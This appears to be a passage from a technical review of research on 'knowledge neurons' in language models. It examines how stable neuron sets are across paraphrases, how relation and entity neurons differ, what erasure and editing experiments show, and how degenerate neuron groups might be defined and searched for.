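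In BERT-base, one neuron in layer 9 passed the filter for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A neuron in layer 10 passed for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. Suppressing the layer 9 neuron also made words such as "two", "several" and "various" less likely, although they had not been used in the search. It had the same effect on "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but can grammatically come before a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together.

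To compare grammar with facts, Niu and colleagues used the number of neurons that pass at 70%, the final threshold after adjustment, and a measure of similarity that needs neither cut-off. For the last one, they scale each query's attribution scores to a vector of length one and put the $n$ vectors side by side in a matrix. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the matrix, the similarity is

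$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

It is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are all at right angles to each other. For two queries, it equals the absolute value of the cosine between their score vectors.

| Model | Measure | Facts (34 relations) | Determiner-noun agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Neurons at 70% | 0.17 to 28.99 | 1.86 to 9.79 |
| | Final threshold | 52% to 96% | 62% to 78% |
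| | Similarity | 0.21 to 0.87 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | Neurons at 70% | 1.54 to 42.13 | 0.06 to 1.32 |
| | Final threshold | 65% to 95% | 45% to 62% |
| | Similarity | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Neurons at 70% | 0.04 to 18.10 | 3.38 to 4.93 |
| | Final threshold | 36% to 80% | 44% to 48% |
| | Similarity | 0.16 to 0.80 | 0.24 to 0.48 |

On every measure, grammar falls within the range of the factual relations in BERT-base and LLaMA-2, but below the least localised factual relation in GPT-2. The claim that grammar localises about as well as facts therefore holds for two of the three models. The ranges for facts are also very wide, so it is easy to fall within them.

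Niu and colleagues say they calculate the similarity measure over every prompt in a dataset, so it is unclear whether the values for facts compare different wordings of one fact or mix different facts that share a relation. The values therefore may not supply the missing figure for agreement before filtering.

Finding a few neurons that recur across sentences and influence the answer is not enough to show that they store a fact, because the same procedure also finds such neurons for the grammar of "those horses". A model may still store grammatical regularities and facts in much the same way, and the neurons found for Ireland may hold something about Ireland. Niu and colleagues go further and argue that feed-forward neurons hold "token expression patterns", not grammatical or factual knowledge.

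Part of their case is that suppressing the neurons rarely changes the model's prediction. In the four BERT tests they report, it overturned at most 5.2% of the grammatical predictions. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These results are good evidence that the neurons don't determine the answer alone, though a neuron could still hold part of a fact.

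### Templates that no person would write

ParaRel's templates are all ordinary English sentences, which limits the diversity of the queries. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared them with templates that a computer had optimised to get correct answers. One of these, for the continent where a place lies, reads "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". Others consist of vectors that match no words. The machine-made templates worked better. In the language model OPT-1.3b, accuracy was 28.8% with human templates, 46.1% with machine-made strings of tokens and 58.0% with vectors.

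Kervadec and colleagues measured which feed-forward units each template activates. They count a unit as active for a template if its value is above zero for more than 20% of the relation's subjects. The activation overlap of two templates is the Jaccard overlap of their active units, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, the average overlap ranged from 33 to 66 for templates of the same type and from 13 to 26 for templates of different types.

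These figures may overstate the gap. The pseudocode in the paper pairs every template with every template of the same relation, including itself, which gives an overlap of 100. With about six human templates per relation, about one pair in six would be a template paired with itself. If the published averages include these pairs, an overlap of 33 among human templates would drop to about 20 without them.

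This measure differs from the overlap of coarse sets. A unit can be active without affecting the answer, and the 20% rule pools all the subjects of a relation, so the measure captures what a template activates in general and doesn't isolate single facts. It does show that a model can reach an answer with quite different units active. Among human templates, pairs with more activation overlap also gave the same answer more often, with correlations of 0.66 in OPT-350m and 0.60 in OPT-1.3b. Between human and machine-made templates, the correlations were between -0.04 and 0.13.

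The refined set therefore probably depends on which templates are chosen, because a neuron counts as shared only across those wordings. If four of the nine queries for Ireland were machine-made, which nobody would normally want, a neuron specific to natural sentences would appear in at most five of the nine sets and miss the 70% threshold.

### Neurons for relations and for entities

More recent work looks for neurons that serve a whole relation. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-2 7B and 13B for neurons whose activation separates prompts about one relation from prompts about others. They ranked the neurons by how well they separate these prompts and took the top 3,000 for each of 12 relations. In the 7B model, 3,000 is 0.36% of the 835,584 feed-forward neurons they counted, a total that includes the output columns of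 each layer as well as the intermediate units.

They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts per relation that they had kept out of the search. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the new facts had different subjects, the damage cannot come from neurons tied to particular subjects. This fits the relation-erasing experiment in BERT-base and makes it more likely that some refined "fact" neurons are really relation neurons.

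The held-out prompts used the same templates as the search, so some of the 3,000 neurons may respond to a phrase such as "The CEO of" and have no role when the prompt is worded differently. Translating the prompts changes the wording, and switching off the neurons still lowered accuracy in most of the five other languages tested. But in the 13B model, switching off the neurons for a landmark's country destroyed performance in English and left it largely intact in German.

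The other explanation is that these neurons promote particular answer words. Liu and colleagues separated the subjects, but there are only seven continents, so hundreds of facts about which continent a landmark is on must share answers. A neuron that makes "Asia" more likely would look like a relation neuron in this test. Liu and colleagues suspect that the number of distinct answers matters. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on the constellation of a star from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after they switched off 50,000.

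The relation sets also overlap. The sets for a person's occupation and for their position in a sport share 297 neurons, whereas random sets of the same size would share about 11. The sets for mother and father share 2,053, partly because many of the same people appear in both. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to the kinds of things the relations connect. For instance, the neurons for a company's chief executive overlap with a separate set they found for the concept "company", although most neurons belonged to a relation or a concept but not both.

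In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) kept the entity fixed and varied the relation, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues did. Their prompts included "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". For each of 200 well-known entities, they ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently the neurons responded to the name, then tested the top one on separate questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 neurons passed, meaning that the model lost much of its knowledge of the entity without breaking down in general.

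The other 69 had also ranked top for stability, so a neuron can respond reliably to an entity across prompts and still fail a test of whether recall depends on it. In one example, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of a neuron for Barack Obama by -3, a much stronger intervention than setting it to zero. Recall about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level on their scale, while recall about Trump stayed at 99.6%. The evidence was weaker in the other six models they examined.

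Nearly all of these entity neurons were in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, at the position of the name. Liu and colleagues' relation neurons were mostly in the middle layers of Llama-2, and Dai and colleagues' refined neurons were mostly in the top layers of BERT-base, at the position of the answer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) similarly reports that the relation begins to control the output at the last token in the middle layers, and the specific entity only in late layers. The models and methods differ too much to combine these results, but "the neurons of a fact" could plausibly include several kinds with different functions.

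### Telling the kinds apart

Dai and colleagues varied the template and held the fact fixed, Liu and colleagues varied the fact and held the template fixed, and Yona and colleagues varied the relation and held the entity fixed. To separate the kinds of neuron, an experiment has to vary all of these. Suppose a neuron has a high attribution score for "The capital of Ireland is ___". Five further queries would help to show why:

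| If the neuron is tied to | "Ireland has its capital in ___" | "The capital of France is ___" | "France has its capital in ___" | "James Joyce was born in ___" | "People in Ireland mostly speak ___" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the template | low | high | low | low | low |
| the relation | high | high | high | low | low |
| the answer word | high | low | low | high | low |
| the subject | high | low | low | low | high |
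| the fact | high | low | low | low | low |

The refining filter uses only comparisons like those in the first column of queries, where every neuron scores high unless it is tied to the template.

Real neurons will rarely be this tidy, so it makes sense to estimate how much each factor contributes. Within one relation, the score of a single neuron for fact $f$ and template $t$ can be split into

$$s_{ft} = \mu + \alpha_f + \beta_t + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

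Here $\mu$ is the neuron's average score over the whole relation, $\alpha_f$ is what a particular fact adds, $\beta_t$ is what a particular template adds, and $\varepsilon_{ft}$ is the rest. A relation neuron has a large $\mu$, and a template neuron has a large $\beta_t$ for one or two templates. If $\alpha_f$ is large for Ireland, the neuron could be tied to the fact, the subject or the answer, and the queries about Joyce and the Irish language are meant to separate these. A large $\varepsilon_{ft}$ would mean that the neuron matters for one fact in one wording, as query localization predicts, or that the scores are noisy. A score can't exceed the answer's probability, so each score should first be divided by that probability. Otherwise, templates that the model handles badly will appear to have weak neurons.

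Selection and testing also need to use different templates. With eight templates, a researcher could pick the neurons using four, then measure their scores and suppress them on the other four. The control neurons should come from the same layers and have similar activations.

Most of this would take little compute with BERT-base. Dai and colleagues' queries already combine every fact of a relation with every template. Their search took 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine queries, so scoring all 27,738 facts again would take roughly 100 hours.

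## What happens to the neuron set when a query is paraphrased

Chen and colleagues looked for the knowledge neurons of two queries in GPT-2 that differ by a single word, "Suleiman I, who has the position of ___" and "Suleiman I, who holds the position of ___", and found largely the same neurons for both. When they made the same change to a query about Christoph Ahlhaus, a German politician whose position in ParaRel is "mayor", they found mostly different neurons. The change of wording alone therefore can't explain why the neurons changed for one fact and not the other.

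### Overlap across ParaRel paraphrases

Chen and colleagues extended this comparison to 27,610 facts in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. They compared the coarse sets without first filtering for shared neurons. They scored each fact's consistency as the share of all neurons found for its paraphrases that appeared for more than one paraphrase, and classed facts scoring below 0.1 as inconsistent.

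To make sure that the results didn't depend on one attribution method, they used three:

- Dai and colleagues' method, which raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value.
- Sequential integrated gradients, which Joseph Enguehard designed for scoring the words of a sentence. It starts from a sentence with one word masked. Chen and colleagues adapted it to neurons.
- Their own earlier variant, whose baseline is the neuron's activation when end-of-text markers replace all the words in the query.

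| | GPT-2 | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent facts, depending on the method | 44–47% | 60–61% | 82–85% |
| Inconsistent facts according to all three methods | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Average score of consistent facts | 0.21–0.25 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.16–0.19 |
| Average score of inconsistent facts | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Average score of all facts | 0.13–0.15 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.05–0.06 |

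(The last row is a weighted average of the two groups, calculated from the published figures.)

The 42% must be the share of facts on which all three methods agree, because it is smaller than the share for any single method. Chen and colleagues call it a union in the published paper, but the column heading in their 2024 preprint is an intersection sign.

The methods agree closely. If they classified facts independently, all three would label only about 10% of facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, and the highest possible overlap is 44%. The low scores are therefore not specific to one method. However, all three add up gradients of the same answer's probability, so they could share a weakness.

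The fixed cut-off is the same for every model, so the rise from 42% to 77% doesn't come from a change in the cut-off. With Otsu's separate cut-offs, the three methods agree on 53% of facts in GPT-2 and 70% in both LLaMA models, so the difference between the LLaMA models depends on which cut-off is used.

Even the "consistent" facts aren't very consistent. At a score of 0.21, about four in five of the neurons found for a fact turn up for only one of its wordings. This sounds worse than it is, because a neuron that recurs in nine wordings counts once, while nine neurons that each appear in one wording count nine times. It is more useful to know what share of a query's neurons also turn up for some other wording. If $r$ is the consistency score and the recurring neurons appear in $t$ sets on average, that share is

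$$\frac{rt}{rt + 1 - r}$$

The value of $t$ must be between 2 and the number of wordings. With nine wordings, a score of 0.21 means that between 35% and 71% of a query's neurons recur in at least one other wording. A score of 0.03 means that only 6% to 22% do, so at least 78% of the neurons appear in one wording alone, which is hard to reconcile with a small, fixed set for each fact. At the cut-off of 0.1, the range is 18% to 50%. This is much more ambiguous, because a fact could score just below 0.1 even though nearly half of each query's neurons are the same in every wording.

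The scores may be low because the models haven't learned many of these facts. A model that hasn't learned a fact might well produce "mayor" through different neurons each time. Chen and colleagues speculate that consistent facts may be the ones a model has learned well. They seem to have kept all 27,610 facts for every model, including those the model gets wrong. In one of their later examples, the unedited model describes Ahlhaus as the current mayor of Bremerhaven, when he had been mayor of Hamburg.

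The heatmaps for Suleiman and Ahlhaus raise the same doubt. Chen and colleagues label the values as activations, but the scale stops at about three millionths, far below typical activations in GPT-2. If these are attribution scores, no single neuron accounts for more than a few millionths of the answer's probability, and GPT-2 may barely predict "Shah" or "mayor". Scoring the facts that a model answers correctly in every wording separately would show how much this matters.

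### Five wordings of each fact in GPT-J

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 facts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge, and had GPT-4o rewrite each query four times. Using Dai and colleagues' method, they found an average of 15.3 neurons per query, then compared the neuron sets for each fact's five wordings in pairs.

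Unfortunately, the paper contradicts itself about the result:

| | Introduction | Description of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 27.5% | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing, which locates layers | 37.3% | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits, which locate chains of components | 32.7% | 7.2% |

The paper's final comparison table gives the same figures as the description of the experiment, so 37.3% is probably the right overlap for knowledge neurons. Huang and colleagues make another slip in the limitations section, where they name GPT-2 as their base model.

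The paper doesn't define "overlap" for this experiment, but later uses the fraction of each set's neurons that are shared, averaged over the two sets. By that definition, an overlap of 37.3% means that two wordings share about 5.7 of their 15.3 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.23. An overlap of 27.5% would mean 4.2 shared neurons and a Jaccard overlap of 0.16. Most of the neurons change with the wording in either case, but the overlap is still far above chance, since two random sets of this size in GPT-J would share only about 0.0005 neurons on average.

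These sets agree better than those of a typical inconsistent fact in Chen and colleagues' study, where at most 22% of a query's neurons recur in any other wording. They could be about as stable as the sets for that study's consistent facts. The two studies use different models, facts and paraphrases, so we can't tell which of these differences matters.

The percentage for causal tracing is similar, but the overlap is less impressive because Huang and colleagues kept the top three layers for each query. Two random choices of three layers from GPT-J's 28 would overlap by 11% on average.

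Huang and colleagues conclude that capabilities such as solving GSM8K maths problems can be localised, but individual facts can't. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons they found for one half of 1,600 GSM8K problems overlapped by 96.4% with those for the other half. But they averaged attribution scores over hundreds of problems before comparing these sets, which removes much of the variation between prompts, whereas for facts they compared single prompts. A fairer test would split many paraphrases of a fact into two halves, average the scores within each half, and compare the resulting neuron sets.

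*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the overlap between different facts, using 6,000 sampled pairs. In LLaMA 2 7B, a fact had 26.4 neurons on average, and two facts shared 2.7 of them, or about 10%. In Mistral 7B, two facts shared 1.0 out of 22.3, or about 4%. (The figures for LLaMA 3 8B must contain a mistake, since an average of 3.7 shared neurons is impossible with a median of 3 and a maximum of 4.) Paraphrases in GPT-J therefore seem to share more neurons than different facts do in these models. However, Wang and colleagues kept only neurons that several wordings share, while Huang and colleagues compared single queries. Measuring both kinds of overlap in one model with one method would give a much better comparison.

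### Changing one query with another query's neurons

Two neuron sets can share few neurons and still each affect both queries, for instance if many neurons score just below the cut-off. To check this, researchers have to test the neurons found with one wording on another.

Chen and colleagues did this by suppressing and amplifying five sets of neurons for each query and measuring the relative change in the answer's probability:

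- **Own:** the neurons found for the query itself.
- **Union:** all the neurons found for the fact's other wordings.
- **Intersection:** the neurons found for every one of the other wordings.
- **Recurring:** the neurons found for more than one of the other wordings.
- **Random:** as many random neurons as there are in the query's own set.

The query's own neurons had a large effect for both consistent and inconsistent facts. For inconsistent facts, the other four sets had much less effect, especially the intersection. For consistent facts, the gap was smaller.

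Part of this result was inevitable, because attribution selects a query's own neurons for their effect on that query. And if the wordings of a fact share almost no neurons, the intersection is nearly empty and can't have much effect. The union is more informative, because it usually contains several times as many neurons as the query's own set but still had less effect on inconsistent facts. This is good evidence that the neurons found with other wordings matter less for the query being tested.

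Chen and colleagues also tested permanent changes to the model. They set the weights of the selected neurons to zero and checked whether the model could still answer the original query, its paraphrases and some unrelated queries. To measure general damage, they used the model's perplexity on passages from Wikipedia. The published scores for erasure are one minus the accuracy, so a generalisation score of 0.30 means that the model got 30% of the paraphrases wrong after the edit. These are the results for LLaMA 3 8B:

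| Facts | Neurons erased | Original query wrong | Paraphrases wrong | Unrelated answers changed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One query's | 28% | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Consistent | Union of all queries' | 30% | 35% | 20% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One query's | 34% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Union of all queries' | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For consistent facts, erasing one query's neurons affected the paraphrases as much as the original query. For inconsistent facts, it affected the original query about eight times as often as the paraphrases. GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 showed the same pattern. After the erasure, GPT-2 got 47% of paraphrases wrong for consistent facts and 9% for inconsistent ones, while LLaMA 2 got 34% and 11% wrong.

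This is the strongest evidence in the study that low overlap has practical consequences. Chen and colleagues formed the groups by comparing neuron sets, then compared the groups on a separate measure, the model's answers. Unlike their significance test on the consistency scores, this comparison could have produced the opposite result.

It also weakens the objection that the models never learned the inconsistent facts. After the edit, GPT-2 still answered 91% of the paraphrases for these facts correctly, which would be implausibly high for such a small model if the test covered all of ParaRel. Chen and colleagues probably tested only facts that the model already answered correctly, or else they counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's answer before the edit. If they tested only facts it already answered correctly, the contrast between the two groups can't be due to facts the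 model hadn't learned.

Chen and colleagues also replaced facts by swapping answer embeddings in the neurons' weights, as Dai and colleagues had done. The results were similar. When they edited one query's neurons in LLaMA 3, the new answer carried over to 29% of paraphrases for consistent facts and 8% for inconsistent ones.

### What erasing the union does

Erasing the union for an inconsistent fact seems to make LLaMA 3 lose the fact by damaging its knowledge in general. The share of paraphrases it gets wrong rises from 4% to 40%, but half of its answers to unrelated queries also change, and its perplexity more than doubles. In LLaMA 2, 45% of paraphrases are wrong and 48% of unrelated answers change. Only GPT-2 shows a clear difference between the two rates, with 60% of paraphrases wrong and 30% of unrelated answers changed, although its perplexity triples.

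The percentages for paraphrases and unrelated queries aren't strictly comparable, because an unrelated answer counts as changed even if it was wrong before the erasure. A control that erases the same number of random neurons, or the union for a different fact, would show how much of the effect is specific to the original fact's neurons.

Some of the figures also look imprecise. The union is the same whichever wording of the fact is treated as the original, so if every wording takes a turn as the original, the original query and its paraphrases should go wrong about equally often. They mostly do, but for consistent facts in LLaMA 2 the original goes wrong 30% of the time and the paraphrases 55%.

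In one example of this damage, Chen and colleagues tried to change Ahlhaus's position from mayor to general. The model described him as a German general when they edited one query's neurons, but when they edited the union, it gave him posts in both the army and the navy and called him mayor of both Hamburg and Bonn.

Even for the query that Chen and colleagues used to find the neurons, erasing them produced a wrong answer only about a third of the time in LLaMA 3, so they usually aren't necessary for answering it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, transformers can represent the same information redundantly across many components, depending on the input. Other neurons may be able to take over from the erased ones, which is the idea behind degenerate groups.

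### Choosing neurons that matter in every wording

Chen and colleagues then looked for a smaller set that would work across paraphrases. For each neuron, they computed the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its attribution scores over all the fact's queries, and combined them into what they call a consistency-aware score:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = 0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

A neuron scores higher if it contributes to the answer in every wording of the query, and lower if its contribution varies between wordings. Neurons were kept if they scored above 0.3 times the highest score.

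How strict this is depends on the number of wordings. Suppose a neuron has an attribution score of $s$ for one of $k$ wordings and zero for the rest. Its mean is $s/k$ and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{k-1}/k$, so

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{s}{k}\left(0.7 - 0.3\sqrt{k-1}\right)$$

This is negative with seven or more wordings and positive with six or fewer. So when a relation has few templates, a neuron that matters for only one wording can still enter the set if its score for that wording is high enough.

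Erasing the selected neurons worked much better for inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3. The model got 30% of paraphrases wrong, compared with 4% when Chen and colleagues erased one query's neurons. Perplexity rose by 9% rather than 105%, and only 12% of unrelated answers changed. The effect on the original query was 34% with both methods. For consistent facts, the choice of method made little difference, which makes sense if one query's neurons already work for the others.

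They also tested the method on a series of 100 edits to LLaMA 3, repeated five times. The average success rate on paraphrases was 41%, compared with 8% when they edited the neurons for a single query. But the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the new method. By the end, only 39% of the answers to unrelated queries were unchanged, compared with 48% for single-query neurons.

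Chen and colleagues see the success of this score as further support for query localization, but it seems to me to be partly evidence against it. If the neurons of an inconsistent fact belonged to individual queries, no small set of them should affect most of the wordings without badly damaging the model. The result suggests that at least some inconsistent facts have neurons that contribute in many wordings but rarely pass the threshold for any given query.

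This isn't conclusive, because Chen and colleagues don't describe testing the neurons on new paraphrases. They calculated the score from all of a fact's queries, so the selected set may partly be a smaller version of the union, with a few strong neurons for each wording. A test on held-out paraphrases would distinguish a set of neurons shared across wordings from such a mixture.

### Random neurons as a control

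Huang and colleagues questioned whether suppressing and amplifying neurons is a valid test. They used GPT-J and questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, to compare knowledge neurons with an equal number of random ones, counting how often the correct answer's probability moved in the expected direction.

| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled: probability rises | 85.1% | 72.3% |
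| Doubled: probability falls | 14.9% | 27.7% |
| Set to zero: probability falls | 72.4% | 82.6% |
| Set to zero: probability rises | 27.4% | 17.6% |

Doubling the knowledge neurons raised the probability somewhat more often than doubling random ones. But zeroing random neurons lowered it more often than zeroing the knowledge neurons. Huang and colleagues conclude that these interventions don't establish a link between the neurons and the fact.

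The counts only show the direction of the change, though, so a drop from 0.600 to 0.599 counts as much as a drop from 0.60 to 0.10. Dai and colleagues based their argument on the size of the effect. Chen and colleagues' five-set test also measured size, and in that test random neurons had much less effect on inconsistent facts than the query's own neurons did.

The counts themselves are also strange. Given how attribution selects knowledge neurons, setting them to zero should lower the probability in nearly every sample. It rose in 27.4%, which may be because the neurons interact when several are set to zero together, or because Huang and colleagues located them with a different query from the one they tested. Setting a few random neurons to zero should raise the probability about as often as it lowers it, unless the random set was large enough to damage the model. Knowing the number of neurons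 and the average change in probability would clear up much of this.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result with random neurons, in an experiment that also tests a new wording. They rewrote each fact as at least five questions and kept the neurons that enough of the questions shared. They then combined pairs of facts into harder questions, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of Holden Caprice?" The model has to work out that General Motors made this car and then recall who chairs General Motors. Wang and colleagues assumed that both facts would use the same neurons in the combined questions as in the simple ones.

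They tested the instruction-tuned versions of three models on 1,072 such questions and set the neurons for both facts to zero. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly, it then got this many wrong:

| Neurons set to zero | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons for both facts | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Equal number of random neurons | 9% | 26% | 4% |

The combined question is a new sentence that needs the same facts, though it isn't a paraphrase. Neurons found with one group of wordings clearly affected the answer in another, and far more than random neurons did. This is good evidence that the filtered neurons' effect isn't limited to the sentences researchers used to find them.

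This result is weaker evidence that the neurons are specific to these facts, because Wang and colleagues don't report how well the models answered unrelated questions with the same neurons switched off. The research on keystone neurons showed that switching off a few dozen neurons can make Llama 3.1 8B fail at everything. A set of around fifty neurons for two facts might include some of these, while a random set of the same size almost certainly wouldn't. Suppressing the neurons of two unrelated facts would have been a better control than suppressing a random set.

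### Stable activation, unstable attribution

Wang and colleagues also measured how active a fact's neurons are under different wordings. They took the 26 neurons they had found for the fact that Paris is the capital of France and computed the neurons' average activation for sentences that end with the word "Paris":

| Sentence | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is ___" | 1.98 | 2.25 | 2.04 |
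| "The capital city of France is ___" | 2.01 | 2.27 | 2.06 |
| Six other sentences, such as "The Louvre Museum is situated in the city of ___" | 1.10–1.37 | 1.40–1.80 | 1.41–1.70 |

The two wordings of the fact gave almost identical averages, both clearly higher than those for the other sentences. The neurons therefore don't respond to just any sentence whose answer is "Paris".

This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' results, mainly because the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues used several wordings to choose the neurons in advance, then tested whether that fixed set stays active, while Chen and colleagues tested whether a new search finds the same set. Wang and colleagues' result also covers only one fact, in two wordings that differ only by the word "city". And an average over 26 neurons can stay the same while individual neurons become more or less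 active.

The results for the combined questions cover many more facts. When a model had to answer such a question without writing out its reasoning, the average activation of the relevant neurons was 8% to 13% lower than for the simple questions, which is a fairly small drop for such a different sentence.

A neuron can be equally active in two wordings and still get very different attribution scores, because the score is its activation multiplied by an average gradient. The gradient depends on everything that happens between the neuron and the answer, including how confident the model already is. Suppose a neuron always adds the same amount $c$ to the log-odds of "Dublin", meaning the logarithm of the probability of "Dublin" divided by the probability of all other words. If the model's probability for "Dublin" is $p$, the neuron's attribution score is

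$$p - \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{c}}$$

Suppose neuron a has $c = 2$ and neuron b has $c = 0.5$. Each neuron has the same activation and the same effect on the log-odds in two wordings of the query, but the model is more confident in the second.

| | First wording ($p = 0.60$) | Second wording ($p = 0.98$) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of neuron a | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Score of neuron b | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| Cut-off (0.2 × the top score) | 0.086 | 0.022 |
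| Coarse set | {a, b} | {a} |

Neuron b drops out of the second set even though it is as active as before and contributes as much to the log-odds. The relative cut-off doesn't prevent this, because greater confidence reduces the weaker neuron's score by a larger factor.

Differences in confidence may therefore cause some of the turnover between paraphrases. They are unlikely to cause all of it, since the strongest neuron stays in the set in this example. They also can't easily explain why erasing one query's neurons left 96% of the paraphrases intact for inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3. Computing attribution scores from log-odds instead of probabilities would show how large the effect is.

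### The state just before the answer

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, studied stability inside the model by recording the vector at the last position of a query, just before the model produces its answer, rather than by looking at individual neurons. All the feed-forward and attention layers up to that point contribute to this vector. The study used 4,411 facts and maths problems and 16 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

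Each item's question was paraphrased, put in a new format, given added context and translated. For each type of change, a single transformation shared by all items accounted for 93% to 96% of the squared distance between the original and new vectors. This suggests that a new wording mostly shifts the vectors for all facts in the same way, much like the template term $\beta_t$ in the breakdown of a neuron's score.

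Shi and colleagues removed this shared shift and divided the remaining movement by the typical distance between two facts of the same relation. If $d$ is the result, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, their stability score is

$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

A score of 0.5 means that a change of wording moves a fact as far as the typical distance to a different fact. For factual questions, the average score ranged from 0.30 in OLMo 2 1B ($d$ of roughly 2.3) to 0.64 in Llama 3 70B ($d$ of roughly 0.6). In Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.41 ($d$ of about 1.5). So the vectors are far from fixed, even without the shared shift. But the scores combine paraphrases with translations and other changes, so paraphrasing alone may well move the vectors less.

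Among the items that Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly in the original wording, the more stable ones were also more likely to stay correct under other types of change (84%, versus 66% for the less stable ones). However, larger or more accurate models weren't consistently more stable.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced the vector at the last position of a reworded query with the one from the original query. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when they used the vector from a different fact with the same relation. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the model, the figures were 38% and 36%, so the vector there still carried little information specific to the fact.

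The high figure for the late layers is not very surprising, because by then the vector nearly determines the next word. Two wordings could also produce similar late vectors through different neurons, so only comparing the neuron sets in the same models could show whether the neurons are the same.

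## Degenerate groups of neurons that can stand in for one another

If several of a model's neurons can do the same job, the model could answer two wordings of a query through different neurons. Biologists call this ability of different parts to do the same job degeneracy. *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1999) uses the term for parts that differ in structure but can perform the same function. *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) describes the genetic code and the immune system as well-known examples. In the genetic code, several three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid.

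Redundancy is narrower than degeneracy. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, uses it for identical parts with identical functions, whereas the functions of degenerate parts overlap only partly. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives the example of a boat, which has redundancy if it has two engines and degeneracy if it has sails and oars. Either sails or oars will move the boat, but only the oars work without wind. In a language model, deleting a redundant neuron would do no harm as long as its copy remained, while deleting a degenerate one could damage other facts that depend on it.

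### Two conditions for a group

The team that later proposed query localization brought the term to knowledge neurons in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, a 2023 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2024. Let $N$ be a fact's knowledge neurons, and let $P(N)$ be the probability of the correct answer when all of them are active. $P(N \setminus S)$ is the probability after suppressing the neurons in $S$. A group $D$ is degenerate if

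$$P(N) - P(N \setminus S) \le T_{\text{low}} \quad \text{for every } S \subsetneq D$$

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus D) > T_{\text{high}}$$

The first condition means that suppressing only part of the group lowers the probability of the answer only slightly, and the second means that suppressing the whole group lowers it a lot. The paper gives no values for the two cut-offs. The first condition is strict for a large group, because any single neuron left unsuppressed has to be enough to keep the answer likely.

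The team assumes that the members of a group also help to store other facts, but neither condition involves a second fact, so a group that meets both could be merely redundant. It would be easy to test the assumption by suppressing one member and checking which other facts the model then recalls less well. It is plausible that there would be some, because the refined sets in BERT-base often share neurons when their facts have the same relation.

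### Searching for pairs

A fact with $k$ knowledge neurons has $2^k$ possible groups. For 26 neurons, about the average that Wang and colleagues found in LLaMA 2 7B, that is 67 million. The team therefore considered only groups of two, of which there are $k(k-1)/2$, or 325 for 26 neurons. The search takes two steps:

1. Suppress each knowledge neuron alone, and drop it from the search if the probability falls by more than $T_{\text{low}}$.
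2. Suppress every pair of the remaining neurons, and record the pair if the probability falls by more than $T_{\text{high}}$.

These steps check the definition completely for a pair, because a pair's only parts are its two members. But the search misses larger groups. If any one of three neurons is enough to produce the answer, suppressing two of them has little effect, so no pair of them passes the second step.

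The first step also conflicts with how neurons are chosen for the search. With a baseline of zero, attribution selects neurons that affect the probability on their own, and the pair search then discards those whose individual effect is too large. If the top score is 0.50, the usual threshold is 0.10, so with a $T_{\text{low}}$ of 0.15, only neurons that lower the probability by 0.10 to 0.15 when suppressed could form pairs. Two perfect substitutes would both score about zero and never enter the search. The nonzero baseline in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* doesn't help, because changing one perfect substitute to any other value would still not change the probability.

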